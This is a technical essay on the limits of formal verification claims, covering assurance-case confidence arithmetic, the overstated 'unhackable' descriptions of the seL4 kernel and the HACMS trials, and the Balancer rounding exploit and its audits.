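The case for this function starts with the tool's report of success. Because the tool is sound, the C code meets its contract whenever the assumptions hold. The assumptions do hold, and the compiled program matches the C code, so the function on the aircraft always returns an angle between −L and L. Every angle in that range is safe, so the function never passes on a dangerous command. If any of the four side claims is false, the conclusion no longer follows, even if the proof is flawless.

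The first side claim is the hardest to support, because no proof can show that a specification requires the right behavior. Littlewood and Rushby (2012), in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, give an example from February 2005, when two engines of an Airbus A340 stopped over Europe because their tanks were empty, although other tanks held plenty of fuel. Two computers could control the fuel pumps, and the healthier one was supposed to send the commands. The system judged one computer healthier even though a fault kept its commands from reaching the pumps. A separate component monitored the fuel level, but the warning computer ignored its alarm unless both control computers had failed. Littlewood and Rushby attribute the emergency to requirements based on a mistaken idea of how to judge a computer's health. As with the 737 MAX, a proof that the software met its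 requirements would probably have succeeded.

The fourth side claim can become false after certification. In *Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases*, Abeywickrama, Fisher and colleagues (2025) propose monitors that detect violated assumptions while a system runs and reopen the claims that depend on them. Their example is a robot that patrols a nuclear store and changes its behaviour when radiation exceeds set levels. So far they have built only the design stage, in which a tool rewrites part of the assurance case whenever the results of one of their two model checkers change. Such automatic rewriting would also help with proofs about outdated versions of the code.

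Assumptions can also get lost between lower-level claims and the higher-level claims they support. Cohn noticed this in informal summaries of the VIPER proofs. *Towards a compositional semantics for quantitative confidence assessment in assurance arguments* (Herd, Kelly and colleagues, 2026) offers a formal remedy. If a claim G depends on an assumption A, the case records it as "G given A", and every claim above it keeps the condition. Developers can remove the condition only by stating how confident they are in A and what would follow if A were false.

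### The probability of perfection

Assessors must decide how much a proof reduces the chance of failure. Testing alone cannot show that this chance is low enough for the most critical systems. Bloomfield and Rushby give the target for catastrophic airliner failures as about one in a billion flight hours, and a test that long would take around 115,000 years. After n hours without a failure, and with no other information, the chance of surviving another n hours is only about 50%. But if assessors are already 95% confident that the system has no critical faults, the same test can support a prediction about ten times as long. A proof can help justify that confidence.

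Littlewood and Rushby call software "perfect" if it will never suffer a critical failure. They avoid the word "correct" because software can be correct with respect to a flawed specification. Perfect software may still have harmless faults, such as a misspelt message. A valid proof is evidence of perfection but doesn't guarantee it, so an assessor assigns a probability that the software is imperfect. One way to interpret this probability is as the share of programs with a critical fault among all those that similar teams, using similar methods, might have written for the same task.

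The idea is most useful for a system with a backup. Littlewood worked on the problem while assessing Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station with two protection systems, either of which can shut down the reactor. The main one had about 100,000 lines of code, too many for anyone to claim it was perfect, so the requirement was that it fail no more than once in 1,000 demands. The backup was simple and hard-wired.

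If both channels are merely reliable, assessors cannot multiply their failure probabilities. Two channels that each fail once in 1,000 demands do not necessarily fail together once in a million, because a demand that is difficult for one is often difficult for the other. Perfection avoids this problem. Let p_A be the probability that channel A fails on a demand and p_B the probability that channel B is imperfect. The system fails only if A fails and B is imperfect. Littlewood and Rushby make the worst-case assumption that an imperfect B fails whenever A does. Then

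P(system fails) ≤ p_A × p_B.

The two probabilities can be multiplied because B is either perfect or not, regardless of which demand arrives. Once both probabilities are known, a failure of A on one demand gives no further information about whether B is perfect.

Nobody knows p_A and p_B in practice, so assessors must estimate them, and multiplying the estimates also requires assuming that the assessors' beliefs about the two numbers are independent. Suppose they believe there is a 1% chance that both teams misunderstood a requirement. If both did, A fails on one demand in ten and B is certainly imperfect. Otherwise, neither has any faults. The average of p_A is then 0.001 and the average of p_B is 0.01, so multiplying them gives 0.00001. But the true probability of failure is 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.001, which is 100 times higher.

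Littlewood and Rushby give such shared causes a separate probability, C, and assume that the system always fails if one is present. The bound becomes C + P_A × P_B, where P_A and P_B are the assessors' estimates. With C = 0.00001, P_A = 0.001 and P_B = 0.01, the total is 0.00002. If better evidence reduced both estimates to 0.0001, their product would fall by a factor of 1,000, but the total would only roughly halve, because C would not change.

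This is a careful way to combine a proof with tests, but its inputs are weak. Littlewood and Rushby suggest that a probability of imperfection between 0.01 and 0.0001 is credible for thoroughly verified software, but admit that nobody has experience in assessing such numbers. An assessor's beliefs about the two channels are also unlikely to be independent, a problem that Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues returned to in *Modeling the probability of failure on demand (pfd) of a 1-out-of-2 system*.

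### What removing doubt about a proof is worth

The same reasoning applies to a single verified component without a backup. Suppose that:

- the doubt that the proof holds of the real system is 0.01;
- if it doesn't hold, the component fails with probability 0.001;
- causes outside the proof, such as a broken sensor, produce a failure with probability 0.0001.

The total probability of failure is at most

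0.01 × 0.001 + 0.0001 = 0.00011.

The total is an upper bound because the sum counts a failure twice if both causes occur together. Removing all doubt about the proof would reduce the total by about 9%, to 0.0001. Halving the failures from unverified causes would reduce it by about 45%, to 0.00006.

The proof was still useful. If the assessors had to assume that the component was faulty, the bound would be 0.0011, ten times higher. The proof has already removed most of the risk it can, and most of the remaining risk comes from elsewhere. But if the doubt were 0.1 instead of 0.01, the two sources of risk would be equal, and removing the doubt would halve the total.

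If the scope of a proof isn't stated, readers can't see the last of the three numbers. A buyer who is told only that the system is "verified" may assume that the proof covers every cause of failure and estimate the risk at 0.00001, which is eleven times too low. A manager with money for one improvement may spend it on a second proof checker, which would reduce the risk by at most 9%, when better sensors would reduce it more. Both need to know what the proof leaves out, even if nobody can put an exact number on it.

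### Doubts and defeaters in Assurance 2.0

Bloomfield and Rushby first set out a stricter form of assurance case in *Assurance 2.0* (2020). It requires the smaller claims to imply the larger one, whereas in an ordinary case they may only make it likely. Bloomfield and Rushby argue that anything weaker than implication leaves a gap that could hide a safety flaw. A developer therefore can't go directly from "the code has no memory errors" to "the code is secure". The case has to include the missing claims, such as that the code checks passwords properly, and support those too.

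The whole argument must also be indefeasible, which means that no credible new information would change the decision. To test this, developers and reviewers attach objections, called defeaters, to particular parts of the case. For the rudder function, a reviewer might object to the first side claim because an angle that is safe at low speed could be dangerous at high speed. That claim and every claim that depends on it then count as unsupported rather than false, because the rudder may be safe for some other reason.

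If the objection is right, the developers have to change the system or the argument. They might make L depend on airspeed and revise the case to match. If the objection is wrong, perhaps because the calling code already supplies a smaller L at high speed, they record the answer for later reviewers. They can also accept the objection as a residual doubt if they show that the risk is small enough.

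Bloomfield and Rushby sort residual risks into four levels. A significant risk is too large to accept, so developers have to remove or reduce it. A minor risk is tolerable alone but might not be when combined with others. For example, when an analysis tool can't decide whether some lines of code are safe, a person has to review them and may make mistakes. Ten such reviews might be acceptable but 100 might not. A group of minor risks is manageable if its total stays below the threshold of concern. Negligible risks, such as warnings about programming style, do not matter even in large numbers.

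The method also helps developers choose what evidence to add to a proof. One measure of how strongly evidence E supports a claim C, which Bloomfield and Rushby take from the economist John Maynard Keynes, is

log [P(C | E) / P(C)].

If evidence raises an assessor's confidence in a claim from 0.5 to 0.9, the base-10 logarithm of the ratio is about 0.26, which has been described as "rather lukewarm". Further evidence adds most if it would probably fail were the claim false. A second proof from the same specification adds less because it would be expected to succeed and would repeat any mistake in that specification. Tests on a real aircraft could reveal such a mistake, so passing them adds more.

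### The dispute over quantified confidence

Bloomfield and Rushby regard numbers as secondary to this logical scrutiny. Other researchers have tried to calculate confidence in an entire case from confidence in its parts. Graydon and Holloway reviewed twelve such techniques and showed by example that nine of them can give implausible results. Of the other three, two were published without a worked example to test, and the third had an unsuitable one.

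Many of the problems come from averaging. Suppose a system has 20 hazards, and the developers are 95% confident that they have controlled each of the first 19 but only 5% confident about the last. The average is 90.5%, which looks reassuring even though one hazard is almost certainly uncontrolled. The average can also change with how developers divide up the argument. Two claims with confidence of 95% and 50% average 72.5%. If the developers split the first into ten smaller claims, each still at 95%, the average rises to 90.9% without any new evidence.

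One technique in the review calculated confidence that a computation was correct as a weighted average of confidence in the specification and confidence in the proof. With equal weights, a perfect proof based on a specification known to be wrong would still result in a middling confidence score.

Graydon and Holloway also objected that most proponents offered only an illustrative example as evidence. One team ran an experiment with 31 master's students and another surveyed 21 safety experts, but neither study showed that a regulator could safely rely on the results. Graydon and Holloway called for controlled experiments or historical studies before anyone recommended such techniques for deciding whether to put a critical system into service.

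Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments*, reply that assessors should calculate confidence only after they have judged the argument sound. The case with 20 hazards would then fail before anyone computed an average. They consider the split into ten claims contrived, because confidence in each smaller claim would normally change as well. They also multiply by confidence in the side claims instead of averaging it in. In another of Graydon and Holloway's examples, confidence that the list of hazards was complete fell from 99.9% to 0.01%, but confidence in safety fell only from about 90% to 86%. Under Bloomfield and Rushby's method, confidence in safety would fall from 89.9% to 0.009%, and the assessors would already have rejected the argument.

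It makes sense to multiply confidence across a proof's side claims, because the argument needs all of them to hold. An assessor who is 99% confident in each of the four, and treats them as independent, can be at most about 96% confident in the result. The new method multiplies doubts instead when different kinds of evidence support the same claim. If testing leaves 5% doubt and static analysis leaves 10%, together they leave 0.5%, provided they fail independently.

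Bloomfield and Rushby's new method replaced two of their older formulas, which they no longer recommend for general use. Those formulas multiplied confidence, or added up doubts, at almost every step, so long arguments always scored badly. In *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025) found that a fragment with seven components needed 99.3% confidence in each to reach 95% overall.

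Their reply deals with the counterexamples fairly well, but it relies heavily on people to judge whether an argument is sound. If they wrongly accept a weak claim, the weakness may still not show in the calculated result. Graydon and Holloway also asked for experiments, and avoiding known counterexamples is not a substitute for them. Bloomfield and Rushby make limited claims for the numbers, which they use mainly to compare arguments and find weak points. The single-component example is best read in the same way, as showing that most of the risk lies outside the proof. That would still be true if every probability were wrong by the same modest factor.

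Decision-makers have misjudged risk using both verbal and numerical estimates. Before the Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba in 1961, American decision-makers interpreted the phrase "fair chance" in different ways, and a number might have prevented the misunderstanding. Engineers were seriously concerned about how the space shuttle Challenger's O-ring seals would perform in the cold before it was lost in 1986, but managers relied on numerical estimates that understated the uncertainty.

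### How practitioners gain confidence

Practitioners seem to side with the sceptics. Bloomfield and Rushby acknowledge that few participants in surveys and interviews about assurance cases have shown much enthusiasm for quantitative methods. One study they cite, by Diemert, Shortt and Weber, reported doubts about whether a nuanced judgement could be "reduced to a number" and whether quantitative methods gave trustworthy results.

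In their own attempt, Barrett and colleagues found it hard to justify the numbers, but they thought the process of producing them could improve a case. They also recommended that people from outside the company look for defeaters, because developers have blind spots about their own systems.

Herd and colleagues try to address the complaint about single numbers by using three that add up to one: belief, disbelief and uncertainty. With their usual settings, eight favourable observations and no unfavourable ones give a belief of 0.8, a disbelief of zero and an uncertainty of 0.2. Eighty favourable observations reduce the uncertainty to about 0.02. An assessor can therefore distinguish a claim with little evidence from one with strong evidence on both sides, whereas a single figure of 50% could describe either. However, someone still has to decide how many observations a proof should count as.

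## The seL4 kernel and the word "unhackable"

A kernel is the part of an operating system that controls the hardware and keeps programs apart. In 2009 researchers at NICTA, an Australian research centre, and the University of New South Wales (UNSW) finished a proof that the C code of their kernel, seL4, meets its specification. They later proved security properties. The project publishes the assumptions behind these proofs on its website, which an engineer could use to write much of an assurance case for the kernel. Journalists and some of the institutions behind seL4 have nevertheless called it "bug free" and "unhackable".

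### What the proofs establish

seL4 is a microkernel, which means that file systems, networking and device drivers run outside it as ordinary programs. It has about 10,000 lines of code, whereas mainstream operating systems have tens of millions. A program can use something, such as a block of memory or a message channel, only if it holds a capability, a token that identifies the thing and lists what the program may do with it.

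A nonprofit foundation now oversees the project. According to the seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Proofs*, the main results are:

- **Functional correctness:** the C code behaves only as the specification allows.
- **Binary correctness:** the compiled code does what the C code does, so nobody has to trust the compiler.
- **Integrity, confidentiality and availability:** without authorisation, a program cannot change other programs' data, learn their information or interfere with their resources.
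- **Correct initialisation:** a startup program hands out capabilities exactly as the system's designer specified.

*Formally Verified Software in the Real World* (Klein, Andronick and colleagues, 2018) gives an example in which component A may send messages to component B and has no other rights over it. Integrity means that whatever A does, it can change nothing outside itself except B's message buffer and thread state. If the designer also gives A write access to B's memory, the kernel, working correctly, will let A overwrite it.

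The properties depend on how the developer configures the kernel. The table summarises the seL4 Foundation's *Verified Configurations* page. A dash means the page lists no such proof. The "fast path" is a shortcut in the code for common operations.

| Configuration | Hosts virtual machines | Functional correctness | Integrity and confidentiality | Binary correctness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32-bit Arm, Sabre Lite board | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
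| 32-bit Arm, i.MX 8M Mini board | No | Yes | – | – |
| 32-bit Arm, hypervisor mode | Yes | Yes | – | – |
| 64-bit Arm | Yes | Yes | In progress | – |
| 64-bit RISC-V | No | Yes, except fast path | Yes | – |
| 64-bit x86 | No | Yes, except fast path | – | – |
| Versions with new real-time features | No | In progress | – | – |

Only the Sabre Lite configuration has the full set. These rows cover seven hardware platforms with finished proofs, while *The Next 700 Verified seL4 Platforms* (Klein, 2025) lists 29 that seL4 runs on. Gernot Heiser, the UNSW professor who led much of the work, acknowledges in *seL4* (2026) that the proofs apply only to a kernel running on a single processor core.

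### What the proofs assume

The seL4 Foundation's *What the Proofs Assume* lists the parts people still have to trust, including the hardware, the code that manages its caches, about 340 lines of assembly on Arm, and about 1,200 lines of code that run when the machine starts.

The proofs also assume that no device misuses direct memory access (DMA), which lets hardware such as a network card write to memory without going through the processor. The kernel protects memory by controlling which addresses each program can reach, but this control doesn't apply to the card. If a faulty driver gives the card the wrong address, the card can overwrite the kernel. Developers must verify or otherwise trust every driver that uses DMA, or use hardware that restricts the card's access to memory. None of the verified configurations takes such hardware into account.

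The confidentiality proof doesn't cover leaks through timing. Murray and van Oorschot point out that it also requires developers to disable the delivery of interrupts, the signals devices send when they need attention. Drivers then have to keep checking their devices.

This proof also missed a leak on the hardware it covered. Arm processors have an instruction that reads a memory location and sets a hidden marker, and another that writes only if the marker is still set and reports whether it succeeded. The kernel failed to clear the marker when it switched between programs, so one program could set it or leave it unset, and the next could attempt a write and learn one bit. The proof's model of the hardware omitted the marker because the kernel never used it. Murray, who had worked on the proof, and his co-authors had warned that a careless port to new hardware might create such a leak. Within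 a month of that warning, Anna Lyons found this one on the platform they had already verified.

Within their scope, the proofs have an excellent record. The seL4 Foundation reports no functional correctness defects in verified code since 2009. By Heiser's rule of thumb, very high-quality software has one to three bugs per thousand lines, so 10,000 lines would normally contain 10 to 30. Over the same period, developers found small defects in every class of unverified code in the kernel and in unverified configurations.

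### Who said "bug free"?

Some of the strongest wording came from within the project, years before the 2014 headlines. According to UNSW's *Code breakthrough delivers safer computing* (2009), Heiser said the team had proved a kernel "100 per cent bug-free and therefore immune to crashes and failures". Klein warned that same year that the proof was not an absolute guarantee.

In July 2014 NICTA and the defence company General Dynamics released seL4's code and proofs as open source. Paganini (2014), in *seL4, Hack-proof DARPA-derived micro kernel goes open source tomorrow*, reported that the kernel was mathematically proven to be bug free. SecurityWeek's *Highly Secure Operating System seL4 Released as Open Source* attributed "bug free" to NICTA, and Vice attributed it to the researchers. But June Andronick, the researcher Vice quoted, claimed more narrowly that the kernel "is correct and guarantees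 isolation between components".

NICTA's chief executive, Hugh Durrant-Whyte, was less careful. When the German chancellor, Angela Merkel, toured the centre, iTnews quoted him calling seL4 "completely bug free and unhackable". The Hacker News' *Can you name which Operating System is most Secure?* (2015) repeated both terms and wrongly described seL4 as a Linux kernel, but doubted that it was unhackable. The press seems to have introduced the confusion with Linux and some of the "hack-proof" headlines, but it didn't invent "bug free", and Durrant-Whyte himself used "unhackable".

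Heiser adjusted the claim to the audience. Writing to a specialist mailing list in *seL4 will go open source on 29 July*, Heiser (2014) described a "bug-free implementation of the spec". The words "implementation of the spec" make this accurate, given the assumptions. Lifehacker Australia later reported Heiser's view that no system is unhackable, but also reported that the software was bug free, without that qualification.

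Institutions kept making broad claims after the headlines faded. The Linux Foundation (2020) announced that seL4 was the first operating system kernel "proved secure", and named neither a property nor a configuration in that sentence. CSIRO, the Australian science agency whose Data61 division had taken over the work, went further in *Game-Changing Innovation Tackles the CyberSecurity Conundrum*, writing that organisations no longer had the "excuse" that they could not prevent a breach. This is the most serious of these overclaims because it extends a result about a kernel to everything an organisation runs, and an attacker who steals an employee's password can cause a breach without a bug in the kernel.

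### The helicopter that the red team could not take over

The claim that seL4 could resist hackers also drew on tests. The High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems (HACMS) programme, run by the American defence research agency DARPA, used seL4 in a quadcopter and in Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, a full-sized helicopter that can fly itself. A red team (professional testers who play the attacker) first attacked the original software. Cofer, Gacek and colleagues report in *A Formal Approach to Constructing Secure Air Vehicle Software* that the team compromised the helicopter within an hour.

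Engineers then rebuilt much of the software. The helicopter has a flight computer and a mission computer, which communicates with the ground and handles the camera. The engineers put seL4 on the mission computer, divided its software into isolated parts, and rewrote critical parts in a language that prevents memory errors. They left the camera software in a virtual machine running ordinary Linux, which they expected to have vulnerabilities.

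The red team had the design documents, models, source code and compiled programs. DARPA's *HACMS* says the team had six weeks to attack the rebuilt helicopter and failed. The engineers then gave the team full administrator rights inside the camera's virtual machine, as if it had already broken in, and the team could not get out of the virtual machine.

The test was repeated in flight in February 2017, with people on board. Cofer and colleagues describe two attacks on the helicopter. In one, a compromised USB device injected a virus that tried to spread from the data-logging software and disable the camera. In the other, malicious camera software tried to change the route and send the helicopter into simulated forbidden airspace. The final version of the helicopter's software stopped both attacks.

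This is impressive evidence, since real attackers rarely start with the source code and a foothold inside the aircraft. But the requirements left out radio jamming and attackers who had stolen an authorised operator's identity. The trials also compared the new design with the old one, not with the same design on an unverified microkernel, so we can't tell how much of the improvement came from the proofs. Heiser, who is not a neutral judge of seL4's rivals, notes that several commercial microkernels, including INTEGRITY, have had critical vulnerabilities, which suggests that a small kernel and good partitioning are not always enough.

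DARPA wrote that the attackers were "mathematically guaranteed" to remain stuck in the camera's partition. This was probably an overclaim. To host a virtual machine, seL4 has to run as a hypervisor, and none of the hypervisor configurations in the table has a finished integrity proof. In 2018 Klein and colleagues reported only functional correctness for hypervisor mode on Arm. The red team therefore seems to have tested isolation that nobody had fully proved for seL4 running as a hypervisor. Klein and colleagues also state that their tools did not provide an overall proof of system security. The helicopter's flight computer ran VxWorks, a commercial operating system without such proofs, and was protected by the mission computer.

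The red team's final report, as quoted by Cofer and colleagues, called the vehicles "resilient against most forms of attack". *SMACCM*, from the researchers' own group, Trustworthy Systems, used the phrase "highly hack-resilient". Both descriptions are fair. The text of WIRED's *Computer Scientists Close In on Perfect, Hack-Proof Code* described only key parts as "unhackable with existing technology", but the headline omitted that limit. Galois, one of the contractors, reposted the article under the same headline.

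### How widely did people misread the proofs?

On 19 February 2018, Murray and van Oorschot found that Google listed over 8,300 pages mentioning seL4 alongside terms such as "unhackable", "hack-proof" or "zero bugs". The figure shows that the association was common, but it does not measure how many people made the claim, because pages that reject the claim can contain the same words. The Hacker News article would count, as would an official page that asks whether seL4 has zero bugs.

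An accurate statement of what was proved about seL4 is also hard to understand. Benjamin Pierce, a leading researcher in the field, reportedly needed about a person-week to understand the main functional correctness theorem well enough to give two graduate lectures on it. A journalist on a deadline or a manager choosing a supplier has to rely on someone else's summary. Even the researchers' wording could confuse such readers. One paper on seL4 described its theorem as providing "guarantees" and also as "not an iron-clad" statement about security. Headlines are likely to include only the first description, though both are correct if the guarantee depends on the theorem's assumptions.

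### The project's remedies

In the 2022 talk *What's verified, what's not, and what does it mean?*, Andronick warned that inappropriate claims could damage seL4's reputation and have serious consequences in real systems. Andronick identified four false inferences.

| False inference | Why it fails |
|---|---|
| I downloaded seL4, so I have a verified kernel | Many configurations are unverified |
| My system uses a verified configuration, so my system is verified | Its design, initialisation and trusted components also matter |
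| The kernel is verified, so it has no bugs | The proofs have assumptions and a limited scope |
| Another product is "verified", so it has equally strong proofs | The word can mean as little as "no division by zero" |

The list of verified configurations deals with the first inference and is probably the most effective remedy. Developers can build the kernel directly from a listed configuration, and the project updates the proofs whenever it merges a change to the code. But the configuration files for the real-time versions have "verified" in their names, although the proofs for those versions are unfinished. The seL4 Foundation's *Frequently Asked Questions* also claims a binary proof for RISC-V that the list doesn't show. The list may be out of date, but a developer can't tell which page is correct.

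The page of assumptions is short and readable enough for an engineer to turn into a checklist, but publishing it doesn't ensure that anyone does the checks. Murray and van Oorschot compare such lists to the fine print of an insurance policy, and the people who most need them are the least able to judge whether a driver misuses DMA. In 2018 the project's FAQ was already Google's second result for "seL4 proofs", so the misleading pages spread even though a correction was easy to find.

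The seL4 Foundation's *What the Proof Implies* answers the question of whether seL4 has zero bugs with "Yes, of course, and no, of course not." According to the FAQ, the answer is yes if the proof's assumptions hold and a bug means a difference between code and specification. It is "potentially" no if a bug means anything that surprises a user. The full answer is honest and useful to a reader who follows the link, but a salesperson can quote only "Yes, of course". The FAQ also calls seL4 "proved secure in a very strong sense", which is easier to quote than the conditions.

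Developers who already use seL4 can learn from Andronick's talk what to check, but it will do little to help their customers. For example, the carmaker NIO has used seL4 in electric cars since 2024. A buyer can't find out from the word "verified" which seL4 configuration is in the car or what NIO has shown about the software running on the kernel.

The trademark is the only remedy with legal force. The seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Trademark Guidelines* forbid companies from using the name to claim that unverified configurations or properties are verified. A company that modifies the kernel may not call the result "enhanced seL4". A company may describe a product as "built on the formally verified seL4 microkernel" if it uses an official release in a verified configuration. The foundation also offers to review claims before publication, which may prevent more mistakes than the threat of enforcement.

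Trademark rules can restrain vendors, but they generally can't stop a journalist from describing seL4 as unhackable. They also don't guarantee that the mark's owner will show restraint. The Linux Foundation, which registered the mark, had itself announced that the kernel was "proved secure". The approved wording is also too broad, because a vendor using the 64-bit x86 configuration, which has none of the listed security proofs, may use the same sentence as one using the Sabre Lite configuration, which has all of them. The foundation could fix this by requiring vendors to name the configuration and its properties, as in "built on seL4 for 64-bit x86, whose C code is proved to meet its specification, except for the fast path".

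## The Balancer exploit and the label "formally verified"

A smart contract is a program that runs on a blockchain, a ledger that many computers maintain jointly. Smart contracts often hold users' money, and anyone can send them instructions, so developers usually hire outside firms to audit the code and sometimes to prove properties of it. Balancer, an exchange that runs on smart contracts, did both. On 3 November 2025 an attacker took more than $100 million from version 2 of the exchange. Most of it came from a type of pool that the verification company Certora had worked on in 2022, but the attack did not contradict anything Certora had proved.

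### A rounding error in a nearly empty pool

People who deposit tokens (units of a digital asset) in a Balancer pool receive pool tokens, which represent shares of its contents. Other users swap one token for another at a price set by a formula. The formula first computes an invariant, a number that represents the pool's total value (Barda, Zaikin and Vanunu, 2025, *How an Attacker Drained $128M from Balancer Through Rounding Error Exploitation*). The price of a pool token is the invariant divided by the number of pool tokens.

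Most of the attacked pools were Composable Stable Pools, which hold tokens of similar value, such as two forms of the currency ether, and let users swap the pool token too. Balancer lets users combine many swaps in a batch and settle only the net difference at the end, so they can sell pool tokens they don't have as long as they buy them back within the batch.

The contracts store amounts as whole numbers of tiny units, with 10¹⁸ units to one ether. Before each swap, a function multiplies the amounts by an exchange rate and rounds down. Brener, Lo Buglio and colleagues (2025), who work for the audit firm OpenZeppelin, found that the attacker repeatedly asked for 17 units from a balance of 18, at a rate of about 1.058. The contract then calculated the remaining balance as

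⌊18 × 1.058⌋ − ⌊17 × 1.058⌋ = 19 − 17 = 2,

where ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down. The correct answer is 1 × 1.058, or about 1. A token costs more as it becomes scarce in the pool, so the attacker paid much too little by being charged as if twice as much remained. Rounding the requested amount up would have given 19 − 18 = 1.

If the pool had held 1,000 ether, or 10²¹ units, the same request would have caused an error of less than one unit, and the profit would have been far smaller than the fee for making the swap.

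The attacker therefore first emptied the pools by selling them pool tokens on credit. The attacker then repeated a cycle of three swaps, which set up the balance, exploited the rounding and restored the balance for the next cycle. Each cycle lowered the invariant, which lowered the price of a pool token. Finally, the attacker bought back the pool tokens at the lower price and kept the difference. Barda and colleagues traced $63 million to a single transaction against two pools.

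Barda and colleagues put the total loss at $128.64 million. CertiK, another security firm, put it at about $130 million, and attributes about $113 million of that to Balancer and most of the rest to exchanges that had copied Balancer's code. Freezes and returns later reduced CertiK's total to $96.4 million.

### Why the proofs still held

Certora's *Breaking Down the Balancer Hack* (2025) lists two properties that the company proved in 2022:

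- users' balances of pool tokens never add up to more than the total supply;
- nobody can create pool tokens without a corresponding increase in the pool's assets.

A simplified attack shows why neither property helped. Suppose a pool has issued 100 pool tokens and holds 100 coins. The attacker sells it 99 pool tokens on credit for 99 coins, halves the price of a pool token through rounding errors, and buys back the 99 for 49.5 coins. There are still 100 pool tokens, and the same users own them, so the first property holds. The attacker has not created any, so the second holds too. But the pool now has only 50.5 coins, and the attacker has the other 49.5.

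Certora has since identified two properties that would have exposed the flaw. One is that swapping one token for another and back never yields a profit. The other is that no operation reduces the value of a pool token. The simplified attack violates both, because the attacker profits from a swap and its reverse, and each pool token ends up backed by about half a coin.

Certora also acknowledges that it simplified StableMath, the library that computes the invariant, and that this "can also mask small, compounding rounding discrepancies". Long chains of multiplication and division are hard for provers to handle. Georgiou's *Designing Solidity Contracts That Don't Fight Formal Verification* gives the usual solution, a summary that describes what a function does without its full implementation.

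As with models of the Wi-Fi handshake, a proof that uses a summary carries over to the real code if the summary allows everything the real function can do. Such a summary could be enough to prove that balances never exceed supply, because that property doesn't depend on prices, but it may allow unrealistic prices that make the round-trip property impossible to prove. A summary that uses exact arithmetic has no rounding, so the round-trip property may become provable, but the proof would miss this attack. Certora didn't specify in its post which kind of summary it used.

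The choice of properties probably mattered more, because the attack would have satisfied both 2022 properties even if the model had included StableMath's exact arithmetic. The public could not easily have seen this. Certora's *Stable Pool* (2022), the summary on its website, called the implementation "correct with respect to the formal rules" that Balancer and Certora had written, but did not list those rules. It did name three contracts and the exact version of the code.

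### What the other auditors had examined

OpenZeppelin audited version 2 twice in 2021. According to a comment beside the rounding function in the code it first reviewed, there would be no rounding error unless another contract changed how scaling worked. The developers later added pools that changed scaling by including exchange rates.

Brener and colleagues write that OpenZeppelin's audits came before the flaw. Their timeline supports this for the first audit but only partly for the second. When the second audit began on 23 August 2021, the flaw had been in another type of pool for five weeks, though it was outside the audit's scope. The developers added the forerunner of the Composable Stable Pool on 20 September, ten days after the second audit ended.

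*Balancer hack analysis and guidance for the DeFi ecosystem*, by the security firm Trail of Bits, reports that the firm's October 2021 review raised the same vulnerability in a related type of pool. The reviewers could not tell whether anyone could exploit it there, so they marked its severity as undetermined and recommended thorough fuzzing. In 2022 the firm reviewed Composable Stable Pools themselves, but StableMath was explicitly out of scope.

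| Review of version 2 | Scope | Relation to the flaw |
|---|---|---|
| OpenZeppelin, February–March 2021 | Vault (which holds all pools' tokens), early pools | Flaw did not exist yet |
| Trail of Bits, April 2021 | Vault, early pools | Flaw did not exist yet; similar rounding problems found |
| OpenZeppelin, August–September 2021 | Changes to one early pool and StableMath | Flaw present in other pools, out of scope |
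| Trail of Bits, October 2021 | Linear Pools, forerunner of Composable Stable Pools | Flaw reported, severity undetermined |
| Trail of Bits, September 2022 | Composable Stable Pools | StableMath out of scope |
| Certora, September 2022 | Composable Stable Pools | StableMath simplified; properties did not cover swap prices |

The faulty rounding happens outside StableMath, but it affects prices only when StableMath uses the rounded amounts. Both 2022 reviews therefore covered the right contract but did not fully examine the calculation that made the flaw profitable.

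### From a list of audits to a number

Counting audits leaves out most of this information. Balancer keeps a list with its code that gives the scope, firm, date and supported version for 11 reports. The list includes a warning that audits do not guarantee correctness and that some contracts changed afterwards. Balancer's documentation page *Security* kept the scopes and dates but dropped the versions and the warning. It introduced the list as "full audits" with four firms, although one of them, ABDK, had examined only the Timelock Authorizer contract. After the attack, Rekt's *Balancer*, an article on a site that covers such thefts, counted "over a dozen audit reports", though it also described Certora's two properties accurately.

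Trail of Bits' October 2021 report included a warning, but it adds one to the number of audits, just as a clean report would have. Certora's proofs also add one, because Balancer lists Certora's work under "Audits". A customer could therefore come to think of the whole exchange as "formally audited".

The problem spreads further when other projects copy the code. Spearbit (2024) reviewed a version of Balancer's code for Berachain, a blockchain whose exchange, BEX, suffered the same attack a year later. Spearbit described its review as "a snapshot in time" that did not guarantee against a hack.

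### The label as a selling point

Security firms' marketing is less cautious than their reports. Certora's *Audits with comprehensive coverage* quotes a customer, Jeff Wu of Notional, who calls formal verification the company's most powerful tool for building a "secure, impenetrable system". Balancer's documentation advertised a joint programme that gave other projects two weeks of code review and $10,000 in credit for Certora's prover, and listed a smoother route to market as one benefit.

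It is hard to tell how well such labels predict losses. OpenZeppelin points to more than 700 critical and high-severity flaws it found before release. This is good evidence that audits find bugs, but not that an audited exchange is safe. A comparison of losses at audited and unaudited exchanges would have to allow for size, since exchanges with more money can afford more audits and are also more attractive targets.

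AMBCrypto reports that Balancer's deposits fell from $443 million to $186 million after the attack. The fall is about twice the amount stolen, so many users probably withdrew their money. But they would have had reason to do so whether or not they had trusted the label, so the fall in deposits doesn't show how much users had relied on the audits either.

### Are loop bounds disclosed?

Certora's prover unrolls loops much as CBMC does. According to Certora's *Loop Unrolling*, it makes one copy of a loop's body by default if it can't determine the number of iterations. The default "pessimistic" mode includes the equivalent of CBMC's unwinding assertions. The "optimistic" mode leaves them out. The manual calls this mode unsound and warns that it "may hide bugs".

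Certora discloses bounds in its full reports, but often far from the main claim. The table compares three Certora reports: *Formal Verification of OpenZeppelin* (2022), *Security Assessment & Formal Verification Final Report SiloCore v2* (2025) and *Formal Verification Jupiter Lend* (2026). Silo and Jupiter Lend are lending services.

| Report | Broad claim | Limits given elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
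| OpenZeppelin | Contract satisfies its specification "in all scenarios" | Misses violations that need more than one loop iteration, or three for one contract |
| SiloCore v2 | Contracts "correct with respect to the formal rules" | Two loop iterations; token prices of 0.5, 1 or 3 only |
| Jupiter Lend | Verified properties hold "for all possible inputs" | Loops unrolled at most once; all tokens in the vault proofs have nine decimal places |

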